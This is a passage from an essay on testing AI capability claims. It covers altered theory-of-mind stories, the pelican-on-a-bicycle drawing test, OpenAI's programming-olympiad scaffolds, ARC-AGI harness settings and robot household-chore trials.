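GPT-3.5 seems to have learned that people in stories like this look for things in the wrong place. That rule gives the right answer for the standard version but the wrong answer for all eight variants.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average would suggest. A machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the small products, so a score of 99% would overstate how well it can multiply. The argument is persuasive when the failures form a pattern, as they do in the table. A single slip would mean less, since people who know how to multiply also make mistakes.

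Kosinski had argued that either the models have a theory of mind or psychologists' tests for it don't work. Ullman replies that a test may be valid for people but not for machines, because examiners already know a good deal about how people think. Keystone sets depend on the same kind of background knowledge.

### How to check a pass with altered versions

Ullman's method is useful well beyond stories about popcorn. An evaluator can apply it to almost any test in five steps:

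1. **State the ability the task requires.** For the story about the cat, it is working out what John believes from what he has seen and heard.
2. **Write new versions that need the same ability.** Some should change details that do not matter, such as names and objects, and keep the answer the same. Others should change one detail that does matter, so that the answer changes too. A system that has memorised the answer may pass the first kind but will tend to fail the second.
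3. **Give the new versions to people.** If they disagree about the answers, or find the new versions much harder, the alteration has changed more than it was meant to.
4. **Run the system on the original and the new versions.** The settings, tools and number of attempts should be the same.
5. **Compare the two drops.** Suppose a system falls from 95% to 60% and people fall from 96% to 90%. The new versions are slightly harder for everyone, which explains about 6 points of the system's drop. The other 29 need another explanation, such as memory or a lost clue.

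The third step is easy to skip. Ullman, for example, did not measure how people answered the altered stories, and relied instead on developmental research showing that even young children understand transparency and trust.

Erik Arakelyan and colleagues tested whether models judged the logical relation between two sentences consistently. According to Ananya, they rephrased only sentences that a model had classified correctly, and kept only the versions that both people and models judged to have the same meaning as the original. Models still changed as many as 58% of their decisions on sentences from outside the training data.

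The check can also work for longer tasks. An agent that writes a compiler for a popular language has probably trained on the source code of several existing compilers for it. An evaluator could ask for a compiler for a newly invented language that is about as complicated, and see how much worse the agent does.

### When a failure is the variant's fault

A system may fail an altered version because the version is badly written. Some of Ullman's stories are open to this objection. In the one where Mark phones ahead, John learns that the cat will be moved, but the text states that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, which might make a careful reader hesitate. The story with transparent containers doesn't say whether John has looked at them, though Ullman found that the errors persisted when the story had John look carefully around the room.

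The other failures are harder to excuse in this way, because Mark moved the cat himself and Sam filled the bag herself.

Formatting can also change a model's answer. GPT-3.5 got one question about the transparent bag right, giving a 58% probability that Sam loves eating popcorn. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported a wrong answer to the same question, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space. This is as good a reason to distrust a pass as to distrust the failure, since a person's idea of what Sam wants would not depend on a space.

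A variant may also require an ability that the original did not. Ullman accepts that the model may have misunderstood the scene, or the difference between "in" and "on", rather than John's mind. If so, it might still reason correctly about beliefs once it knew what a person could see. But that ability would be little help in predicting people's behaviour in ordinary life, where the model would have to work out for itself what they can see.

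### False-belief tests in newer models

Later models did well on the standard stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study that collected many tasks from earlier work. GPT-4 matched people on the false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony, but the tasks were probably in its training data. Researchers also found that GPT-4 passed an original story about what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed reworded versions.

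De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested whether newer reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4, had overcome Ullman's alterations. They wrote a new story for each of his principles because models might have trained on his own stories. They also graded the models' reasoning, so that a lucky answer would not earn full credit.

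The reasoning models consistently did better on altered stories than other models. Claude was the only one whose reasoning the researchers could switch off entirely, so it is harder to say how much of the other reasoning models' improvement came from reasoning. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding a solution but have not acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

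The new stories make exact recall an unlikely explanation, but practice is still possible because the transparent-bag trick has been public since 2023. Ullman foresaw this problem and declined to publish a program for generating variants, since developers could use it to train a model on every kind of exception without showing what the model had learned. He also joked in a footnote that his paper had probably made things harder for later researchers.

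A test can instead require a model to act on its knowledge of beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone a particular belief. On the tasks that involved creating a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and people about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time, only a little below people, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 36%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34% and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku zero. Without the human score for comparison, a reader might take Claude Sonnet 4.5's result as proof that it could not reason about beliefs.

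In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside models to see how they pass, working mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components respond when the representation is an outdated photograph, and even in tasks that use no natural language.

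Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the pass is meant to show. The mechanism works on very different material, so the model was doing more than recalling stories. But if it passes partly by detecting that something is out of date, its success is weak evidence that it understands jealousy, tact or motives, which are also part of what people mean by theory of mind. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms in the model that deal specifically with beliefs.

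### A pelican on a bicycle

Since October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison has given new models the same one-line request for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. An SVG is an image written as code, so the model must specify each wheel, wing and pedal as a shape with coordinates. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison explains that he chose the subject because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, pelicans can't ride bicycles, and no laboratory seemed likely to train a model for such a silly task.

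The pelican-drawing test began as a joke about how hard it is to compare models, but for about a year, better models tended to draw better pelicans. The only obvious reason for drawing to improve along with writing code or answering questions is that developers were improving many abilities at once.

The link between a model's pelican drawings and its general ability weakened in April 2026. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (2026), Willison reports that a small model running on his laptop drew a better pelican on a bicycle than Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle's frame wrong. He doubted that the small model was more useful overall. By July, according to *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026), the link was "mostly severed". The Chinese model GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although Willison did not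 think it was as capable as Fable. He added that the drawing does not test whether a model can use tools reliably through a long job, which he thinks now matters most.

Many readers suspected that laboratories were training models to draw pelicans riding bicycles. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison replied that he would catch them by trying other animals on other vehicles, where the difference would be obvious. An OpenAI employee had also denied that the company optimised for SVG art. When the laptop model won the pelican test, Willison gave both models a test he had kept secret, a flamingo on a unicycle. The laptop model won that too, so a memorised pelican did not explain the result.

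### Forty-eight animals and vehicles

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) turned these spot checks into an experiment. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 requests and gave each to seven models three times, which produced 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, vehicle and action in each drawing from 1 to 5.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the famous pairing of the two 42nd of 48 combinations. These rankings don't rule out training on these subjects, because a bicycle is harder to draw than a skateboard and would probably score lower even after some training. Castillo therefore estimated how far each laboratory exceeded the score predicted from the subject's difficulty, for pelicans, for bicycles and for the two together.

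Of the 21 results, only Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.27-point advantage on bicycles was statistically significant, and about one in 21 should look significant by chance. GLM-5.2 had the largest advantage on the exact combination, 0.35 points, but chance could also explain it.

The experiment makes blatant training for the pelican unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller effect because its margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Castillo also compared each laboratory with the average of all seven, so if every laboratory had trained on pelicans equally, the benefit would have looked like a sign that pelicans on bicycles were easy to draw. All the ratings came from one model, whose consistency he did not check.

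A laboratory that trained its model on SVG drawing in general would get better results on all 48 requests, and Castillo acknowledges that his method could not distinguish such a laboratory from one with a better model. Google seems to have done something like this. In posts collected under the tag *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (2026), Willison calls Google the only laboratory whose staff he knows have worked on SVG specifically. Jeff Dean, a senior Google scientist, had earlier shared a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car.

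Training a model to draw is not cheating, and the model does gain the skill. A good pelican on a bicycle supports the claim that this skill transfers to other animals on other vehicles. But the drawing is no longer much of a guide to whether the model is good at anything else, which is what had made the test interesting. Altered versions of the test can expose a model that has learned only one picture, but finding out whether skill at drawing goes with skill at programming requires testing programming too.

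The pelican drawings from late 2026 are much better than the first ones, and within a single model family, better models still draw better pelicans to some extent. In *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"* (2026), Willison judged that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon drew better pelicans than Neon, and Neon better than the cheaper Hydrogen. Yet Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on a general index of ability, and Hydrogen's drawing became competitive with Neon's when Hydrogen used about six times as many tokens. GLM-5.2 made better drawings than the leading American models, but two versions later, GLM-5.4 drew a bicycle that did not look as if it could steer.

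Willison now also asks new models to use real map data to animate Yonkers, a city just north of New York, standing up as a giant robot and stomping through the boroughs.

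## Removing the help that was built for one test

Developers can help a system pass a test by training it on similar tasks, as Google seems to have done with SVG drawings, or by writing a scaffold that handles the parts the model does badly. If they disclose the help, the narrow claim still holds. The engineering claim is harder to judge, because the help may substitute for something a general method could soon supply, or it may be the main reason the system passed. An evaluator can often find out which by removing the help and rerunning the test.

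### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues against treating success at a single task as evidence of general ability, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and look up the closest match to whatever is on the screen. With enough stored situations, it would play very well but be useless at anything else.

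Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. But if an engineer studies a puzzle from an IQ test and writes a program that solves it, the intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

He therefore separates two kinds of generalization. *System-centric generalization* means handling situations that are new to the system. *Developer-aware generalization* means handling situations that are new to both the system and its developers. A robot that opens an unfamiliar lock shows only system-centric generalization if its engineer had studied that lock and programmed the robot to open it.

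Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the idea of intelligence reduces entirely to this, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. The point about buying skill doesn't depend on the definition.

Chollet cites OpenAI Five as an example of skill that comes from extensive practice rather than general ability. It beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, but it could play only 16 of more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. Although the system was narrow, the engineering claim could still hold for it, as it could for other skills gained through practice. Handwritten knowledge supports that claim less,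 because people have to write it anew for each task.

### Chess, where the method did not generalise

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. The computer scientist Allen Newell had written in 1973 that chess involves planning, search, evaluation and several kinds of learning. He was drawing on studies of people, and many researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities.

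Deep Blue played chess by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations and choosing the move that left it best off against the strongest replies. According to Chollet, researchers had learned how to build a chess machine, but neither that knowledge nor the machine could generalise beyond similar board games.

Without its chess-specific parts, such as the rules for judging a position, a chess program is a method of searching through moves in games where both players can see the whole board. That method is useful for draughts, but not for writing a letter or repairing a program.

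In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, mastered chess by a more general method. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human knowledge of strategy. This does not make Deep Blue's success evidence of general ability, because AlphaZero came twenty years later and used a different method.

AlphaZero also shows the risk of dismissing a method too early. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, it had no applications outside board games. Five years later, DeepMind used AlphaZero's learning algorithm to prove theorems.

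### OpenAI's entry in a programming olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Contestants get ten hours over two days to solve six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks of varying difficulty. They can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

For the 2024 contest, OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi from o1, its first reasoning model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how. OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and taught it the contest's submission format. Its researchers then devised a strategy for the contest:

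1. **Divide the problem.** They made a separate version of the problem for each subtask, leaving out information about the others.
2. **Write many programs.** The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
3. **Create test inputs.** The model wrote programs that generated random inputs, and other programs that checked whether those inputs obeyed the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, until it had 256.
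4. **Group the candidates.** The system ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. This saves submissions, because programs that behave alike will usually get the same score.
5. **Rank the groups.** Each program's score reflected a learned estimate of its quality, its errors on the generated inputs and any failures on the public examples. A group received its members' average, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI tuned the weights on problems from earlier olympiads.
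6. **Submit up to 50 programs.** The system rotated among the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it was solved. It also used solved subtasks to rule out candidates for harder ones.

The model did much of the work, but people decided what it should do and used their knowledge of the contest, such as how it awards partial credit.

The o1-ioi system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. A gold medal required about 360. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points.

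OpenAI also measured how much each part of the help added on problems from CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests. The original o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training raised it to 1807, discarding programs that failed the public examples raised it to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. Discarding those programs supplied 285 of the 407 points that the strategy added. Any programmer would check a program against the examples, so most of this gain came from the least specialised part of the strategy.

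### Why 10,000 submissions were informative

When OpenAI allowed o1-ioi 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection strategy, its score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold. That score is a better guide than the official one to what a general method might soon achieve.

A score of 213 could mean that the model was unable to write better programs, or that it wrote them and the system failed to recognise them. With 10,000 submissions, the system's ability to recognise good programs hardly matters, because the contest's own tests pick out the best one. The score rose by 149 points under that limit, so the model could already write better programs.

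A random selection from such a large pool can easily miss the good programs. If only one candidate in 10,000 is correct, a random choice of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including a correct one. Even if 1% of candidates are correct, the chance is only about 40%.

The system mainly lacked a better way to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. If the score had stayed near 213 with 10,000 submissions, choosing better among its programs would have helped little, because it would have needed to write better ones. Checking one's own work is useful far beyond olympiads, so it was reasonable to expect better general training to improve it.

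Scoring 362 points with 10,000 submissions is not a gold-medal performance. Each submission gets a verdict from tests that contestants cannot see, so the extra submissions gave the system far more help of another kind. In ordinary work, where nobody has such tests ready, one correct program among thousands of wrong ones may be useless. OpenAI also kept the contest training, so it had removed only part of the specialised help.

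### A stronger model without the strategy

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, the successor to o1. This time the researchers did not divide the problems, generate test inputs for the model or group its answers. They had o3 write 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation. It scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold.

o3 still needed to check its solutions, but it had learned to do some of the checking without a scaffold written for the purpose. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes this to reinforcement learning and notes that it partly reproduces the strategy people had designed for o1-ioi.

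Choosing the 50 programs that took the most computation is still a selection rule, if a crude one. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tried a similar rule on the 2025 olympiad with a different model. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277, while choosing at random scored 300. The rule may work better for o3, but it does not appear to add hidden expertise.

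The 57-point difference between o1-ioi's selected and random submissions isolates the strategy's value better than the comparison between o1-ioi and o3, where the model changed too. The o3 result is direct evidence for the engineering claim, since a system could win gold without the strategy.

The o3 run also took place after the contest, when the problems were already public. OpenAI reports that the model's training data ended before the contest and that a search found no contamination.

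The scope of the engineering claim is less certain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, OpenAI used no specialised strategy, and o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. Its CodeForces rating rose to 2724. The method therefore improved both contest programming and ordinary software repair, but developers can check answers automatically in both, so the results are weaker evidence about work whose quality is hard to check.

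### Later programming olympiads

Two later projects show how differently the same check can turn out. The table gives scores out of 600.

| Year | System | How it chose submissions | Score | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-ioi | 50 at random | 156 | About 360 |
| 2024 | o1-ioi | 50 by the full strategy | 213 | About 360 |
| 2024 | o1-ioi | Up to 10,000, no selection | 362 | About 360 |
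| 2024 | o3 | 50 with the most computation | 396 | About 360 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 50 at random | 300 | 438 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 50 by grouping and a tournament | 447 | 438 |
| 2026 | Nemotron Ultra-CC | 50 by its standard strategy | 522 (mean of 5 runs) | 361 |
| 2026 | Nemotron Ultra-CC | 50, with additions for the 2026 contest | 535 | 361 |

In 2025, Samadi and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their strategy resembled OpenAI's earlier one, but they also had the model compare pairs of programs in a tournament. The system reached gold, but would have fallen well short without the strategy. OpenAI also reported a gold medal that year but did not disclose its methods, so outsiders could not tell how well its system would have done without special help.

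In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tested a system during the 2026 olympiad, before the problems became public. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, but followed the contestants' rules on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4, more than the best human contestant's 498.27. For this run, the researchers had enlarged the pool of candidates in the final round and used a more elaborate way of choosing among them. When they later ran their standard strategy five times, the average was only 14 points lower, and at least one run beat the live score. The system evidently did not need the changes to outscore the best human.

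But the standard strategy is "general" only within programming contests. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 contest problems and trained their models on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions. With a single attempt at the 2025 problems, their smaller model scored 130 before contest training and 291 afterwards. It reached 468 when it could revise its programs over five rounds of submissions. Removing only the final additions would suggest that the system needed almost no special help, while removing the contest training as well would suggest that it needed a lot. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming.

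### The mathematical olympiad

Mathematics went through a similar change between 2024 and 2025. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind combined two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's learning algorithm and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems.

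A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported scoring 35 with language models, enough for gold. The models read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs in prose, within the contest's time limit. Nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the models had no formal checker to verify their steps.

Google DeepMind still gave its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general advice on approaching olympiad questions. This is much less special help than a formal proof system with human translators, but a strict test of the engineering claim would remove it too.

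The change also shows that a later method need not develop from the earlier one. The 2025 models worked differently from AlphaProof, rather than using the same method without the help. The 2024 result showed that machines could find the proofs, but it gave much less reason to think that a language model writing in prose would be the next to do so.

### ARC-AGI and attempts to stop developers buying skill

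Chollet designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, to make it hard for developers to raise a system's score by giving it knowledge or training data specific to the test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the official test puzzles are private.

Developers still found ways to prepare. The winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles.

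A second version had harder puzzles, but the foundation suspects that developers' training data covered both versions thoroughly, perhaps by accident. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the best competition entry on the second version had reached 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier.

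The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. If people need 10 actions for a level and a system needs 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. The leading models all scored below 1% at first.

To show how little a score on the public games can mean, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of the games, and then tested them on the full public set. In one game, a scaffold raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it.

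The foundation concluded that specially engineered scaffolds are not a useful way to measure progress towards general intelligence. For its official scores, it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools.

### How two settings nearly tripled a score

A plain scaffold can also distort a result. When OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, it found that the official scaffold kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters.

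OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of deleting its beginning. With both enabled, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

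OpenAI argues that the settings are general because it uses both in its products ChatGPT and Codex, a coding tool. Neither setting contains anything about the games, and both should help with any long task. Chollet largely agreed. According to the research digest MINT Research, he ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all the provider's customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* adds that he wanted developers to report the settings and the cost clearly.

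Some caution is still needed because OpenAI investigated after seeing a poor score. A developer that tried many general settings and published only the best would be fitting its scaffold to the test. That seems a small concern here, since these two settings were already in use. The result also came from the public games, which the foundation considers easier and does not use for official scores.

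On balance, the change looks like better elicitation. The settings stopped the scaffold from erasing what the model had learned, and they didn't tell the model how to play. It is reasonable to object that the two scores don't measure the same thing, because deciding what to remember is part of the ability being tested and a capable system should write good enough notes to manage. But that doesn't make the settings specific to ARC-AGI-3.

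### Later scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% on private games with the standard scaffold, in which the model keeps only its own visible notes. It scored up to 99.9% with a provider adapter, which preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a provider adapter, according to Faisal.

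*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role. With much the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, and on easier games. The adapter explains a large part of the difference between Astra's two scores, but it cannot explain why Astra did so much better than the older model.

General models also seem to have caught up with specialised ones. In the foundation's 2026 competition, the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. This score can't be compared fairly with Astra's, because competition entries have to run offline and are tested on a different set of private games. Still, developers evidently no longer need to build a system specifically for this benchmark to do well on it.

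A perfect score does not establish general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not claim that it does. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that the ARC-AGI series may measure aptitude for a particular class of puzzle, and removing special help does not answer that objection. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users still found faults in GPT-6.2 Astra after its perfect score.

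### Questions to ask about a scaffold

The less information about the task a scaffold contains, the more a pass supports the engineering claim, so an evaluator should find out what information it contains. The program that replays human moves contains the answers, so its score is no evidence of a general method. The o1-ioi strategy contained no answers, but it relied on the contest's scoring rules and on weights tuned to past problems. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about any particular game.

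It also matters who wrote the scaffold, and when. If people wrote it after watching the system fail the same test, they deserve some of the credit for the pass. So do people who had already prepared material that the system used, such as the existing tests that helped an agent build a compiler. But a highly specialised tool can count in a system's favour if the system made it unprompted. In one set of ARC-AGI-3 runs, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and for a maze game with guards it wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict patrols. The ability to write such programs might be useful elsewhere, even though the programs themselves would not be. ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs directly with those of human testers, who had no such tools.

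The most direct question is how well the model performs without the help. To answer it, an evaluator can run the model with and without each part of the scaffold, using the same budget and tasks. Ideally, the tasks should also be new to whoever wrote the scaffold.

Removing one part at a time can mislead, because the effect of one part may depend on the others. With the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning effort settings, but with the provider adapter it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. An evaluator who varied reasoning effort only with the adapter in place would wrongly conclude that effort hardly matters for these games. Testing combinations is safer where the budget allows.

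If a system still passes without the specialised help, the engineering claim becomes much stronger. If it fails, the claim loses support but may still turn out to be true, because a later model may be able to do what the scaffold did. In its own paper, the foundation expects the most general ideas in scaffolds to end up inside models, as happened when developers began training models to reason step by step instead of prompting them to. After such a failure, it is most useful to find out which ability was missing. For o1-ioi, it was largely the ability to recognise a correct program, which o3 then acquired through training. Without its knowledge of chess, Deep Blue would have lacked nearly everything people had hoped a chess champion would need.

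## Applying one method to many comparable tasks

Removing part of a scaffold shows how much a system depended on that part in one test. The engineering claim covers many tasks, so the most direct way to check it is to apply the same method to different tasks and count how often it works.

An evaluator who applies one method to many tasks first has to decide what counts as part of the method. Most people would say a tailor who measures every customer still has one way of making suits. Similarly, a method for building AI systems can include a step that depends on the task, such as collecting training data, as long as the step follows the same recipe each time and someone reports the resources it takes. If the builders have to think of something new for every task, their successes are mostly evidence of their own ingenuity.

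Who picks the tasks also matters. Builders know what their method is good at, and even honest ones tend to choose tasks that suit it.

### Household challenges for robots

In 2025 Benjie Holson, who writes about robotics, published a list of chores as a kind of Olympics for robots. It has five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Most adults could do nearly all of the tasks without much thought, but they are very hard for robots. Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox.

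Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company, which develops AI models for robots, attempted the list that December. Every attempt started from the same vision-language-action model, based on one called π0.6. The model takes in camera images and written instructions and controls a robot's movements, and the company had already trained it on data from robots doing many different things. For each task, the company collected new data, usually less than nine hours of it, and fine-tuned the model by training it a little further on that data.

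| Event | Gold task | Best result within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Turn an inside-out dress shirt the right way and hang it up | Silver, for turning a sock inside out |
| Tools | Use a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange | Silver, for using a dog-waste bag |
| Wet hands | Wash a greasy pan | Gold |

The robot succeeded in 52% of attempts, and its average progress through a task was 72%. If a success counts as full progress, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way on average. A gold medal here therefore shows that the robot has done the task, but doesn't show that it can do it reliably. Physical Intelligence says that the robot was often inconsistent and that it had not tried everything that might raise the success rate.

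As with the two self-driving cars, very different patterns of results could produce the same average. If the method worked about half the time on every task, that would support a broad engineering claim about getting a robot started on a new chore. If it worked almost every time on some tasks and failed on the rest, that would support a stronger claim about fewer chores, and someone would have to find out what those chores had in common.

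These results are more convincing than demonstrations the company had designed itself would be, because the tasks came from Holson's list. The tasks are varied, and Physical Intelligence says that nobody had demonstrated them on a robot before. However, the company chose the list, ran the trials and judged them. It also changed some of the tasks. Holson intended the robots to move around, but the company used a fixed robot for some tasks, and its robot picked up the key from a table instead of taking it from a person. These changes seem minor, and the company disclosed them.

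Physical Intelligence blames its hardware for the two gold medals it missed. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange. The robot did peel the orange with a metal tool, which Holson's rules did not allow, so the gripper seems to have been the main obstacle in that task. These failures are little evidence against the company's way of training robots, but the failure with the shirt does count against a claim that the robot can do the laundry.

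### What the untrained baseline shows

A sceptic might say that nine hours of data about one chore is enough to teach almost any model that chore. If so, the company would have produced each skill separately with its own data, as Chollet warned could happen, and the shared model would have contributed little.

To test this, the company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, which had been trained on images and text but had no large-scale robot training. That version completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average. The difference between 9% and 72% is good evidence that most of what made the method work was already in π0.6 before anyone collected data for the key or peanut butter tasks. Since all the attempts started from π0.6, the baseline supports the idea that successes on quite different tasks depended on one general ingredient.

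Physical Intelligence concludes that large-scale training on robots is essential. That is reasonable for the amount of data it used, but the baseline might have done much better with hundreds of hours of data per task. The company accepts that a robot should be able to learn a given skill reliably from enough examples. But it has shown that prior training makes new skills much easier to add, which an engineering claim requires if people are to apply the method to a long list of chores.

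The baseline also doesn't show how new the tasks were to the model. A model that has learned from robots wiping tables has a much bigger head start on wiping a countertop than on turning a key. An evaluator could investigate this by training a version of the model without any wiping data, then measuring how much more new data it needed to learn the countertop task.

### What separate fine-tuning leaves open

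Each result came from a version of the model tuned for one task. The experiment doesn't show that the version trained on socks could open a door, or that any version could do a chore without new data for that chore. It therefore supports the engineering claim much better than the transfer claim. This might not matter to a factory with ten fixed jobs, which could pay for ten rounds of data collection, but a family would want the robot to handle requests that nobody had anticipated in training.

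More recent results suggest that a single general model can do some of this. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic also showed video of it unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube, but a video of successes doesn't show how often the robot failed. The model may also have been trained on similar tasks, since Anthropic ruled out only explicit training. Still, a model that can take on a new task without fine-tuning provides a kind of evidence for transfer that Physical Intelligence's separately tuned versions could not.

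Holson has admitted that some tasks on his list that he had meant to require a sense of touch did not. The robot's successes on those tasks still support the claim that a few hours of data can teach a new chore, but they aren't evidence that robots have learned to work by feel.

Adding tasks does not correct this kind of error. If an evaluator wrongly believes that keys, bags and oranges all require touch, a robot that passes all three will seem to have been tested for touch three times. The inventors of the Winograd schemas wrote well over a hundred of them and still made a similar mistake about what the puzzles required.

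### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Evaluators can apply this check more widely to large software projects, because they can copy the same scaffold to a new project in minutes and don't have to build a new gripper. The best-known single project is the AI-built compiler mentioned in earlier sections. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler over two weeks, without internet access, using just under $20,000 worth of model time.

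The scaffold gave each agent its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a job by writing a small text file that the others could see, so that two agents would not do the same work. When it finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's, and a loop started a fresh session that looked for the next job. No agent directed the others. Nothing in the scaffold is specific to compilers, so it could be reused on another project.

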